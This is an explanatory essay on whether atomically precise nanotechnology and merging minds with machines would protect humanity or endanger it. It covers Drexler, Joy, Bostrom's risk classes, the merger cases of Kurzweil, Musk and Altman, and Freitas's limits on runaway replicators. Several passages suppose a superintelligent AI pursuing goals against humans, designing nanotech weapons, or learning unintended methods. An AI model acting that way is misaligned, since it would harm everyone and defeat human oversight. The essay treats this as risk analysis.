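# Would nanotechnology and merging with machines make humanity safer, or create new ways to go extinct?

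## What nanotechnology, merger and extinction mean in this dispute

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of nanometres, billionths of a metre, where single molecules and small groups of atoms serve as the parts of a device. Some writers expect its most advanced form to help people join their minds to machines and gradually become posthuman, with capacities far beyond those of any present human. Others expect the same technology to kill everyone, whether the user is a government, a terrorist or a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task). These writers disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the words "nanotechnology", "merger" and "extinction" in different senses.

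### Nanoscience and atomically precise manufacturing

Most of what laboratories and companies now call nanotechnology is chemistry and materials science with very small products. Vaccine makers enclose genetic material in fatty particles about a hundred nanometres across, and chip makers etch transistors with features only tens of atoms wide. In both cases, engineers control the ingredients, the temperature or the pattern of light, but not where each atom goes. In his 1986 book for general readers, *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler called this approach bulk technology and contrasted it with a molecular technology that would handle atoms individually.

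Molecular technology in Drexler's sense means building objects with every atom in a planned position. It is now usually called atomically precise manufacturing, though older texts call it molecular nanotechnology or molecular manufacturing. Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" for it (a 1974 Japanese paper had used the term in an unrelated sense, according to a review on the website Fourmilab), but scientists soon applied the word to almost anything small. By 2013 Drexler had dropped it because hype and bureaucratic mismanagement had spoiled it, according to a reviewer for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE). *Apostolic Succession* (Toumey, 2005) recounts how the chemist Richard Smalley attacked Drexler with open contempt in a published exchange in December 2003, although Smalley, a Nobel laureate, had credited Drexler's *Engines of Creation* with drawing him into the field.

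Almost all claims about merger or extinction through nanotechnology are about atomically precise manufacturing. Better vaccines and faster chips come from other kinds of nanotechnology, so they are weak evidence for or against those claims.

Its basic operation is mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by mechanically holding reactive molecules in chosen positions. In ordinary chemistry, molecules tumble about in a liquid and react wherever they happen to collide in the right way. Drexler gives the example of a large molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface. A chemist can seldom replace one particular hydrogen by stirring in another chemical, because that chemical may react at any of the hundred sites. A mechanosynthetic machine would hold the large molecule still and bring a reactive fragment to the chosen site, so that the bond forms only there. In a 1991 passage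 that the technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, Drexler compares the tool at the end of the machine's arm to a single-shot stapler. The tool comes loaded with a few atoms and attaches them to the workpiece, and the step either works completely or fails completely.

A nanofactory is a proposed machine, perhaps small enough for a desktop, that would make large products by mechanosynthesis, including parts for more nanofactories. Building large objects directly from atoms would be slow. Drexler calculated that a flat sheet of molecular arms, each placing a million atoms a second, would need more than a year to build a slab one metre thick. He proposed that vast numbers of molecular machines make tiny blocks in parallel and larger machines join them into a finished object, much as a brickworks turns sand into bricks and a builder stacks the bricks into a house.

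A replicator is a machine that can copy itself from materials and energy in its surroundings, as yeast does in bread dough when it has sugar and warmth. Because each copy makes further copies, the numbers grow by doubling, which is why people fear grey goo, a scenario in which runaway replicators consume the living world. A nanofactory that depended on mains power and purified ingredients would not be a replicator in this sense, but the difference may be small. Drexler wrote in 1986 that, with the right design, a system of assemblers, his name for the molecular robot arms that do the building, would differ from a replicator only in its programming.

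### From Feynman's lecture to Joy's essay

The idea of nanotechnology is older than the word. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, a lecture given at Caltech on 29 December 1959 and published in 1960, the physicist Richard Feynman asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one in any chemically stable way. He imagined an operator using quarter-scale mechanical hands to make a set at one-sixteenth scale, and continuing downwards until a billion tiny factories were drilling and stamping parts at once. He also passed on a friend's suggestion that a patient might "swallow the surgeon", a small machine that would travel to the heart and cut out a faulty valve. He added that other machines might stay in the body permanently to assist a failing organ.

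The evidence that the lecture founded the field is poor, although popular histories often say it did. Toumey found three citations of it in scientific journals from the 1960s and four from the 1970s. The inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which researchers later used to move individual atoms for the first time, told him the lecture had no influence on their work. Drexler came across a mention of it only while looking up references for his own paper.

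That paper, *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981), reversed Feynman's direction by starting from the molecular machinery in living cells. This machinery includes rotary motors, pumps and the ribosome, which assembles proteins according to genetic instructions. Drexler proposed that engineers first learn to design new proteins, then build simple machines from them, and then use those machines to make a second generation from tougher materials that could work in a vacuum or at extreme temperatures.

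Chemists at the time could not predict how a natural protein would fold into its final shape, which looked like a fatal objection. Drexler answered that an engineer need not understand every protein, only enough of them to find some that work. A protein 1,000 amino acids long has about 10^1300 possible sequences. Even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, there would be 10^600 to choose from. This is a good argument for the first step, but it gives less support to the last step, from protein machines to machines that can build nearly anything. For that step, Drexler relied on analogies with enzymes and synthetic chemistry.

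*Engines of Creation* brought the proposal to a general audience. In it, Drexler forecast that assemblers would arrive within ten to fifty years, between 1996 and 2036, and would bring cell repair, cheap spaceflight and abundance. One chapter, "Engines of Destruction", covered the dangers of replicators and of oppressive states that would no longer need their citizens. Drexler later made the technical case in his 1991 MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, and in the book that grew out of it, *Nanosystems* (1992), which the EA Forum's entry *Eric Drexler* describes as a graduate-level survey. Both are works of design and calculation that give methods for modelling machines with moving parts a few nanometres across and apply them to computers and manufacturing systems that nobody had built.

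Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the danger to public attention in April 2000 with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the magazine *Wired*. Joy had enjoyed Drexler's book in the 1980s but turned to other things after physicists told him nanotechnology might never work. Two conversations changed his mind. In the autumn of 1998, the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that humans were going to become robots or fuse with them. The following summer, a physicist friend told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules were now practical.

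Joy concluded that the products of nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics, unlike bombs, can copy themselves. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and well-guarded information, whereas he expected small groups to be able to use the new technologies with knowledge alone. He proposed relinquishment, a decision to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

Critics such as Brown and Duguid replied quickly. They recalled futurists of the 1950s who predicted a miniature nuclear generator in every house when industrial reactors were barely past the design stage, and pessimists who foresaw only nuclear apocalypse. The comparison has held up well, at least on timing. Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years", but it had not happened by 2020.

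### Three routes to merger

Merger is the joining of human minds with machine intelligence. Joy took the idea from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes people gaining near immortality by becoming one with robotic technology. The term can refer to three quite different operations, and nanotechnology is used differently in each.

The mildest form of merger is the brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both, while leaving the biological brain whole. Surgeons already implant such devices, built with ordinary electronics, but the electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Nanotechnology would supply smaller sensors, and far more of them. In his foreword to *Engines of Creation*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined devices that could travel along capillaries, the finest blood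 vessels, to enter and repair living cells. A machine of that size could also sit beside a neuron and record from it.

Gradual replacement goes further, with artificial parts taking over the work of brain tissue piece by piece, perhaps while the patient stays awake, until little or no biological tissue is left. The parts would have to be extremely small, because the brain does much of its work at synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Drexler expected molecular engineers to build computers smaller than a synapse and a million times faster. If that is right, size would be no obstacle, but engineers would still need to know exactly what each replacement part must do.

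The last route, whole brain emulation or uploading, replaces the biological brain with a computer running a detailed copy of that brain's workings. On the hopeful view, the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness continue in the copy. Nanotechnology would be used to scan the brain. In 1981 Drexler described molecular devices that would remove frozen tissue in layers as thin as one atom and record each layer. He singled out the brain because its function depends on the detailed three-dimensional structure of intertwined cells. He proposed the method for repairing frozen tissue, but the same record would also serve for emulation, though making it would take the original brain apart.

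### Four ways to lose the future

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. Many later writers have adopted this definition. Bostrom sorted such outcomes into four classes, and nanotechnology or merger can produce all four.

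A bang is a sudden extinction, whether accidental or deliberate. Bostrom listed examples roughly from most to least probable. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, with someone releasing replicators that eat the biosphere, poison it or block out the sun. Accidental grey goo came sixth, below nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence.

In a crunch, human life continues but humanity never becomes posthuman. This could happen without any catastrophe if the transition proved too technically difficult.

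A shriek is a posthuman future that achieves only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom imagines one uploaded person improving their own mind, with each improvement making the next one easier. The upload soon outthinks everyone else, perfects nanotechnological designs and prevents others from uploading. The future then follows the preferences of a single egoist.

Whimpers are slower disasters, in which a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses what made it worth having. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve fast, and those who spent nothing on play or other unproductive pleasures would tend to outcompete those who did. Bostrom adds that the most competitive activities may not involve consciousness at all.

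Bostrom's definition of existential disaster does not mention *Homo sapiens*, which has consequences that many people find strange. If every human being chose to become an upload over two centuries, and the uploads went on to lead rich and varied lives, no biological humans would remain, but by his definition no existential disaster would have taken place. A permanent crunch could leave billions of healthy people on Earth and still be an existential disaster. Bostrom openly accepts that failing to develop technological civilisation would be such a disaster. Joy's relinquishment would be one too if it permanently closed off the posthuman future.

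Someone can therefore accept that no biological humans remain and deny that humanity was destroyed, or the reverse, because the first claim is about bodies and the second is about whether what humans began still has a future worth having. Joy doubts that people downloaded into machines would still be themselves, or even human, and thinks humanity may well be lost on that path. He and Kurzweil could agree about every event along it and still disagree about whether humanity had gone extinct.

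Bostrom points out that if a desirable future is defined by reference to the people now alive, even a smooth transition would count as an existential disaster if it came eighty years later, when almost all of them had died. He leaves open whether to define it that way. Whether an upload would be the same person as the original depends on theories of personal identity, and philosophers disagree about those.

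The dispute involves three positions. Merger optimists such as Kurzweil expect people to merge with machines in small steps that leave humanity safer and more capable; the computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Writers who follow Joy fear replicators and nanotechnological weapons in human hands. Others fear a superintelligent AI that would design such machines and use them against everyone. The three groups disagree about whether anyone can build these machines, how much AI would speed up their development, whether a person merged with a machine stays in control, whether a transformed humanity would count as having survived, and whether defence can keep up with attack.

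## The case that a gradual merger would carry humanity through safely

Three technologists have made the best-known public case for joining with machines instead of competing with them. Ray Kurzweil is a researcher at Google, Elon Musk co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, and Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Kurzweil sees merger as the next stage of a very old trend. Musk and Altman fear that AI will outclass people and present merger as the best defence they can think of. Only Kurzweil's version depends on advanced nanotechnology.

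### Kurzweil's timetable

Kurzweil's argument in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) starts from the price of computing. He holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design, a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns. By his count, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was writing as it had in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months.

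He places this trend in a history of the universe with six epochs. The first was physics and chemistry, followed by life, brains, and the technology that humans built with their brains and thumbs. Humanity is now in the fourth epoch. In the fifth, people merge with their technology. In the sixth, their intelligence spreads through the universe and turns matter into "computronium", which is matter organised to compute as densely as possible.

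Human-level AI begins the fifth epoch, and Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that it will arrive by 2029. His test for it is the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He expects that a program able to pass would have to hide some of its abilities, because instant answers to any mathematical problem would reveal it as a machine. He therefore uses "human-level" to mean well beyond the best humans in most fields.

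This part of Kurzweil's forecast has held up well. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts collectively expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus matched his date of 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026. In 2024 he told the radio programme Science Friday that he was keeping his predictions of 2029 for the test and 2045 for the later stages, although AI would probably pass the test sooner.

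Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s people will connect the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. Neurons work at a few hundred cycles per second and digital circuits at several billion. Virtual neurons in the cloud would add layers on top of the biological ones, which he thinks would let people grasp ideas too complex for anyone today.

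Today's implants require surgery, so Kurzweil wants nanorobots to reach the brain through its capillaries and do the job from inside. *We Are the Borg*, a review by the science writer Sam Kean in The American Scholar, describes how doctors would inject billions of nanobots into the bloodstream, and how the nanobots would then travel to the brain and start placing electrodes there. Kurzweil calls this noninvasive, but Kean thinks he is stretching the word.

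Kurzweil expects that by the time the link works, the artificial part of a person's mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. By 2045 he expects people to have extended their minds "many millions-fold", which he calls the Singularity. Going from thousands to millions takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years at sixteen months each, so his 2045 figure roughly matches the price curve if the link starts working in the early 2030s. That figure measures the computing power attached to a brain, and we cannot tell from a price curve whether the person's thinking would improve in proportion.

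The order of events matters more for safety than the exact dates. Kurzweil writes that people will build these interfaces "aided by superhuman AI", so on his account a superhuman AI separate from any human mind exists before the merger and helps engineer it. For at least a few years, the merger cannot protect anyone, and something else has to keep the AI safe.

Kurzweil has since joined an attempt to build the link. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reported for *Fortune* on 3 September that he was becoming an adviser to Subsense, a four-year-old company in Palo Alto. Subsense wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, like an allergy spray. Magnetic coils in a cap would then control the particles inside the brain to stimulate neurons or read their activity. "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain,"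 Kurzweil said at the launch event. The company has raised $27 million, is experimenting on mice, and showed visitors a non-working mock-up of the cap.

The approach resembles what he has wanted for decades. In its own announcement, Subsense (2026) quotes him writing in 2003 that nanobots would be a significant improvement on surgically installed implants. But particles that a cap steers from outside are far simpler than nanorobots that navigate and build for themselves, and they belong to the bulk nanotechnology chemists already practise. If the method works, people could get at least part of the link without atomically precise manufacturing or the replicators that frighten Joy. The method is also a long way from a connected neocortex. The company has not yet begun trials in people, and the 2030s are a little over three years away.

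### What Kurzweil concedes, and why he still expects survival

Kurzweil does not present a safe outcome as guaranteed. In a 2017 Fortune interview, he called biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI "potentially existential risks". In the introduction to his 2024 book, he names two dangers, a devastating pandemic and a chain reaction of self-replicating machines, and warns that if people handle the new technologies badly, "our very survival is in question".

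A later chapter, "Peril", covers nuclear weapons, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI, according to a review published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Kurzweil proposes technical defences against the first three. He thinks AI could reduce the risk that a faulty sensor causes nuclear command systems to launch missiles. Against pandemics, he wants laboratories to sequence a new virus in about a day and use AI to design vaccines quickly. He accepts that malicious people could build dangerous nanobots even if responsible people build safe ones. Against grey goo, or nanobots that replicate out of control, he proposes an immune system of protective nanobots, which would need to be in place worldwide before the replicators began to spread.

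He discusses AI in less depth. According to the Cato Institute review, he distinguishes three dangers. In misuse, the AI does what its operators want, which is to hurt someone. In outer misalignment, the programmers mean well but give the AI instructions that do not match their intentions. In inner misalignment, the AI learns methods of reaching its goal that lead to behaviour nobody wanted.

To counter these, he points to the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines from the Future of Life Institute, and a pledge by countries not to build weapons that choose their own targets. He notes that the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel have not taken the pledge. Even universal agreement would not prevent inner misalignment, which can arise when every developer has good intentions.

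Kurzweil expects humanity to survive partly because of the historical record. He points to falling poverty, rising literacy and a drop in active nuclear warheads from 64,449 in 1986 to about 9,440. These trends are reasonable evidence that technology usually does more good than harm, but they are poor evidence about the risk of extinction, because people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived.

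Another reason is that Kurzweil expects defences to improve along with the dangers. In a 2003 statement reproduced in the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he argued that new technologies look alarming because people imagine them arriving in today's unprepared world. He also thought nobody could stop them. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) had already answered Joy's call for relinquishment on those grounds and asked for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. "This is a race, and there is no alternative," he said in 2003. Nothing in his argument shows that the defenders would be ahead when it matters.

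Kurzweil's main answer to the risks of AI is merger. Nautilus quotes him saying that "the AIs will become part of us", so whatever they do, people will be doing it. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he similarly argued that AI would reflect human values "because it will be us". *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* responds, "But which of us?" It argues that the wealthy and powerful would merge first, and everyone else would follow only if they allowed it. The review adds that people also build and control nuclear weapons, yet few would conclude that those need no regulation.

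### Musk's case for a faster link

Musk was worried about AI before he began selling brain implants. At a conference in 2016, he said he did not love the idea of becoming an AI's house cat and that the best solution he saw was adding an AI layer to the brain, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk reveals details on Neuralink brain-computer with human housecat prevention plan*. He later told Axios, in *Elon Musk*, that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI.

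Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a long 2017 blog article, gives the fullest version of his reasoning. People get information out of their heads slowly, often by typing on a phone with two thumbs. An AI that thinks much faster will gain little from consulting them, so it will act without them. The more separate it becomes, the more likely it is to pursue goals that conflict with human interests. A far faster connection would make the AI part of the person, so there would be no separate AI to turn against people.

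Musk compares merging with AI to adding a third layer to the brain. The limbic system, a set of older brain structures, produces hunger, fear and desire, while the cortex reasons and plans, and nobody feels these as two beings in conflict. The AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex does to the limbic system. The comparison is appealing because the cortex does spend much of its time satisfying the drives the limbic system produces. But those two layers evolved together and die together, whereas an AI running in a company's data centre would be unharmed if the person it was attached to died.

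Muskwiki, a fan site, quotes Musk as saying in a 2024 interview that if an AI communicates at terabits per second and a person at bits per second, "it's like talking to a tree". A terabit is a trillion bits, so by his numbers a link a million times faster than speech or typing would still leave the person a million times slower than the machine. When the blog's author raised a similar doubt, Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but said it was "directionally correct". Serruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, rejects even that weaker claim because bonobos take in and put out information about as fast as humans do.

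Musk has a separate argument about the balance of power. He told Wait But Why that everyone who wanted an AI extension could have one, so billions of human-AI pairs would decide the future together. He said that one Superman with Hitler's personality would be a disaster, but a planet where everyone came from Krypton would be fine. His argument requires only that merged people can check one another, not that they are wise or kind. It fails if one attacker can do more damage than a billion defenders can prevent, which is what people fear about replicators.

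Both arguments depend on the interface arriving in time. Musk said in 2017 that he did not want digital superintelligence to get too far ahead of a merged brain-computer interface. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a July interview with *The Economist*, he predicted that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten. He compared humans' position to that of chimpanzees, and said he had decided to look on the bright side because he saw no way to stop the momentum.

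### Altman's best-case scenario

Altman claims in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that the merger is already under way. He argues that phones direct what people do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. As people improve the algorithms, the algorithms also change them. He doubts that anyone can stop this, since scientific advances tend to happen eventually unless they are physically impossible.

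He argues for welcoming the merger because two species will come into conflict if they want the same thing and only one can have it. In this case, both would want to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond". In his view, humans can either work out how to merge successfully or serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a bigger one). He wants a single team whose members all care about one another's wellbeing. *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) credits the post with setting a standard that many people have come to embrace.

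Altman uses "merge" loosely. He writes that it could mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. The conflict argument supports only the tighter kinds of merger. A person and a chatbot are still two agents that may have different goals, so their friendship does not remove the rivalry he worries about.

Altman's evidence that the merge has begun also weakens his case. He describes algorithms that no single person understands and that he found very hard to resist, to the point of feeling addicted to the internet. In the merger he describes, people are losing control. This makes gradual change less reassuring, as does his own remark that gradual processes are hard to notice.

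Altman's tone was calmer by 2025. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he still expects the merge to happen slowly. He imagines high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces arriving within about a decade, with some people choosing to "plug in" and many others living much as they do now.

### The argument premise by premise

Kurzweil, Musk and Altman differ about the route, but their reasoning about safety comes down to the same few steps:

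1. A separate superintelligence is dangerous because its aims may differ from human aims. This depends on whether such an AI would have both a reason to act against people and the means, which might include nanotechnology.
2. A mind made by joining a person to an AI keeps the person's aims. This depends on whether someone merged with a machine stays in control, and on whether the being that results still counts as human survival.
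3. The joining can be gradual and voluntary. This depends on whether anyone can build the machines it needs, and on how much AI would speed up the work.
4. Therefore merger lowers the risk of extinction. Even if the premises hold, the size of the benefit depends on which technologies arrive first and whether defence can keep up with attack.

Musk and those who fear that an AI would kill everyone agree that a superintelligence separate from humans would be dangerous, and this danger makes merger urgent.

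The case depends mostly on the claim that a merged mind would keep human aims. Strad, a writer on the EA Forum, suggests that if the AI were part of a person, its motives would be tied to that person's more tightly than programming could tie them. Strad also asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give anyone full control of it, but has no answer. Kurzweil's figures add to this doubt, because once the artificial part of a mind has thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, it is unclear why the biological part would keep setting the goals.

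The biological and artificial parts of a merged mind may not think alike. The American Scholar quotes Kurzweil on Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He wrote that its performance seemed human, but the thinking underneath was "quite alien to our own". Kean doubts that people could simply connect their brains to such a system and get anything coherent. A designer could try to make the artificial layers imitate the cortex, but that requires knowing how the cortex works, and Kurzweil admits that scientists have only a vague idea.

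Gradual change is easier to defend than sudden change because small steps give people a chance to spot a fault and turn back, and someone with a modest implant has not risked everything on it. But the optimists also expect very fast progress in AI. If AI compressed decades of work on nanorobots into a year or two, the steps might still be small, but people would not have time to learn from each one before the next.

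It is more doubtful that merger would stay voluntary, and the optimists' own arguments count against it. If people who refuse an interface end up as powerless as pets, few will feel free to refuse. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, supports merger because humans may lose their primacy without it. Ball expects much of the merger to happen through headsets and other devices worn outside the body, and thinks each person has the right to decide how far to go. His main worry is whether anyone will be able to opt out, and he doubts that market forces alone would make that possible.

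Even if we grant all three premises, the argument also requires that nobody builds a dangerous superintelligence that stays separate from humans, or that merged people are strong enough to contain it. Merging some people with some AIs does nothing about the AIs that stay separate. Musk's proposal for billions of human-AI pairs is meant to provide that strength. Kurzweil tends to write as though separate superintelligence will be absorbed, yet his timetable has it arriving before the merger.

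### Copies of people first

In another version of the case, meant to avoid that problem, engineers learn to scan and emulate particular human brains before anyone builds a superintelligence from scratch. The first machine minds more capable than ordinary people would then be people themselves, running faster and in many copies. Nobody would have to write human values into a program, because copying a brain would also copy its values.

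Another attraction of emulation is the extra time it would give researchers. An emulation running a hundred times faster than a biological brain would do a century of thinking in one year. A trusted group of emulated scientists could use that century to work out how to build other kinds of AI safely, while the outside world barely changed. Emulation also avoids the question of who is in charge of a hybrid mind, since no foreign intelligence is attached to the person.

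Uploading also carries risks. A copy of a human being has human faults, and in Bostrom's example of how this could go wrong, an egoistic upload outthinks everyone and imposes its wishes on the future. Small copying errors could also damage the upload's judgement or conscience in ways that are hard to detect from outside. Whether the upload is the same person as the original matters less here, because the safety argument depends only on the copy having decent values.

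The greater difficulty is that the knowledge required to emulate a brain might first let engineers build brain-like AI that is not a copy of any person, with no guarantee that it would have human values. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 but suggests only that people may one day be able to move their memories and personality to a digital medium. For emulation to come first, the world would have to hold back other AI for a long time, or brain scanning would have to improve suddenly.

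### Abundance, long life and space

Optimists expect more from nanotechnology than merger, and the other benefits support their case that the transition would be safe as well as pleasant. Nautilus reports that Kurzweil expects people in the 2030s to master placing matter atom by atom (atomically precise manufacturing) and to print clothes, furniture, solar panels, hot meals and human organs. Picciano's *New Book* reproduces a review in which most consumer goods become free during the same decade and society can easily provide for everyone. Kurzweil's own summary for the Next Big Idea Club, *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, predicts that people will then struggle mainly for purpose and meaning.

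If wars are partly about scarce goods, plenty should make them rarer, even in a world where humans and machines don't merge. But plenty wouldn't prevent the conflict that worries Altman, which is over which species will be dominant, because only one can be.

Kurzweil expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2030, when research adds more than a year to life expectancy for every year that passes. David Honigmann, reviewing the book for *The Spectator*, explains how the gains would build on one another: if people aged 100 begin living to 150, researchers have fifty more years to work out how to reach 200. Medical nanobots would later repair the body from inside. Although curing ageing would not prevent a catastrophe, it would let people now alive see the posthuman future, which answers Bostrom's worry that even a smooth transition comes too late for almost everyone living today.

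The American Scholar doubts that the merger would happen this quickly. Crops take time to grow however fast farmers exchange information, and researchers must test a new drug on living creatures however good it looks in a simulation. Nanorobots in the brain would likewise need years of testing to find out whether they harm the people who carry them, even if engineers could design them faster, unless those people agree to use them before the testing is done.

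Settlement beyond Earth is the part of this case most directly relevant to extinction. In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, human intelligence spreads through the universe, and Altman suggests that by 2035 the world might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonise space the next. Posthumans who did not need air or food could move far more easily than biological humans. A self-sufficient settlement on another planet could outlast a pandemic or runaway self-replicating machines on Earth. It would offer much less protection against a hostile superintelligence, which could also build spacecraft.

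## The danger from replicators and weapons in human hands

Kurzweil counts a chain reaction of self-replicating machines among the few things that could end humanity during the transition he hopes for. People could start one without a superintelligence if they learned to build machines that copy themselves in the open, and then made a mistake or wanted to harm others. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the physicist Freeman Dyson was one of the first scientists to raise the worry. In a 1972 lecture, he assumed that people would learn to build self-reproducing machines in the next century, partly by imitating life and partly by improving on it.

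### Why copying changes the danger

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that replicators built with assemblers should be able to do whatever living things do, and more. Genetic evolution has confined life to one kind of machinery, in which ribosomes build proteins, but assemblers could build everything ribosomes build and much else. He compared this to early transistor computers, which soon beat the best vacuum-tube machines because their parts were better. He warned that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of 1986 could crowd out real plants and leave animals nothing to eat. Tough artificial bacteria able to digest anything could blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days.

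Fourteen years before Joy contrasted self-copying machines with bombs, Drexler wrote that destroying all life with replicators would take "only a single speck made of ordinary elements". Unlike with a bomb, the damage from a replicator depends on how much material it can consume rather than how much its makers built. Joy had spent much of his career on computer networks, where messages can also copy themselves out of control, but the worst outcome there is a disabled machine or network.

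### The doubling calculation

A cube of diamond one micron across (a thousandth of a millimetre) weighs about 3.5 × 10^-15 kilograms. All living things together contain about 1.1 × 10^15 kilograms of carbon, which is about 3 × 10^29 times as much, or roughly 98 doublings. If a replicator weighing as much as that cube and all its descendants copied themselves once an hour, they would match the mass of carbon in the biosphere after about 98 hours, or just over four days.

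For most of that time there would be almost nothing to see. After fifty hours the replicators would weigh about four kilograms. After three days they would weigh some 16,000 tonnes, only one part in 67 million of the biosphere's carbon. Nearly all the destruction would happen on the last day. Starting with a kilogram of replicators instead of a single one would shorten the process by only two days. The total time depends far more on how long each copy takes.

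The arithmetic is right, but it assumes nothing slows the growth. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Robert Freitas (2000), a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first attempt to quantify the limits on that growth. He used the word ecophagy for the consumption of the biosphere by replicators. Before accounting for these limits, he considered a faster case than the one above. The smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If each part went to work as soon as it was finished, the total mass would grow about 2.7 times in each generation, and the biosphere would be gone in a little over two hours.

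Distance is one limit on how fast replicators could spread. Drifting at an average wind speed of ten metres a second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single release point, six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced points, and forty minutes from a million. This limit helps a great deal against an accident, which would normally start in one place, but much less against an attacker who can choose many places.

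Replicators also need fuel and materials. Freitas thought the biosphere was at much greater risk than the ground beneath it because living matter supplies both. Carbon is about a thousand times scarcer in rock than in living things, and rock holds very little usable energy. The plants on a square metre of land hold about ten times the solar energy that reaches it in a cloudless eight-hour day. Some other elements, such as sulphur, are harder to find. The diamond-based designs that existed in 2000 contained up to 41 times as much sulphur, by weight, as living tissue. A replicator that had to wait for its sulphur could take 41 times as long to copy itself, which would stretch the four days to more than five months. A better design might relax this limit by using less sulphur.

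### Heat, speed and detection

Waste heat is much harder to design away. Freitas adopted an estimate of Drexler's that ordinary methods would release about 100 megajoules for every kilogram of machine built. The heat grows as the population grows, until the planet can shed it only by getting hotter. The shortest possible time for the last doubling is

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

E is the heat that the last doubling releases, and S is the sunlight that warms the Earth. The other term is the heat that a planet of radius R radiates at temperature T, where ε measures how readily its surface radiates and σ is a physical constant. For a warming of about 4°C, E is about 5 × 10^23 joules and the denominator is about 10^16 watts, so the last doubling takes 5 × 10^7 seconds, or around 20 months.

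Replicators could finish sooner by running hotter. If they heated the surface to the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take about twelve days, but any more heat would boil the tissue they were feeding on. The four-day figure is therefore impossible for machines this wasteful. It would become possible if engineers cut the waste heat a thousandfold. Drexler thought physics might allow that, but Freitas knew of no design that could do it. Photosynthesis takes about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon, even after aeons of evolution.

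Because of this heat, replicators could not be both fast and hard to detect. Fast ones would show up as hot spots to infrared satellites. If they copied themselves every 100 seconds but kept the average surface temperature below 27°C, heat would begin to slow them when they had converted only 0.001% of living matter, and the remaining seventeen doublings would take about seven months. Replicators slow enough to escape thermal monitoring would need many years, while plants grew back. Freitas estimated that they would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year to exceed the regrowth.

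Freitas concluded that every version he examined would allow early detection. But a world nearly 20°C hotter would be a catastrophe for people whether or not the replicators consumed everything they could, so a limit on how much they consume wouldn't necessarily limit how many people die. Early warning also helps only if somebody is watching and has a defence ready. Freitas thought effective countermeasures feasible, but *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that they would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

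Freitas also considered replicators that would multiply on something other than living matter, and harm life afterwards or indirectly.

| Scenario | Where the replicators would grow | Speed | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey plankton | On the seabed, from methane and dissolved carbon dioxide, before moving onto land | No overall time given | Warmer water near the seabed, once they weigh about 20,000 tonnes |
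| Grey dust | In the air, from its gases, using sunlight | Blocks the sun in about two days | Sunlight 1% dimmer, about 3.5 hours before full darkness |
| Grey lichen | On rock, from elements such as silicon and aluminium, using sunlight | About 2.6 years to equal the mass of all life | Unfamiliar particles in samples of soil and rock |

### An error in the grey dust estimate

Grey dust has by far the shortest warning time in the table. Freitas hoped that better dust monitors could detect it at less than a hundred-millionth of its final mass, which would extend the warning to about 14 hours. He presented his results as limits on how fast replicators could work, but this was a mistake for grey dust.

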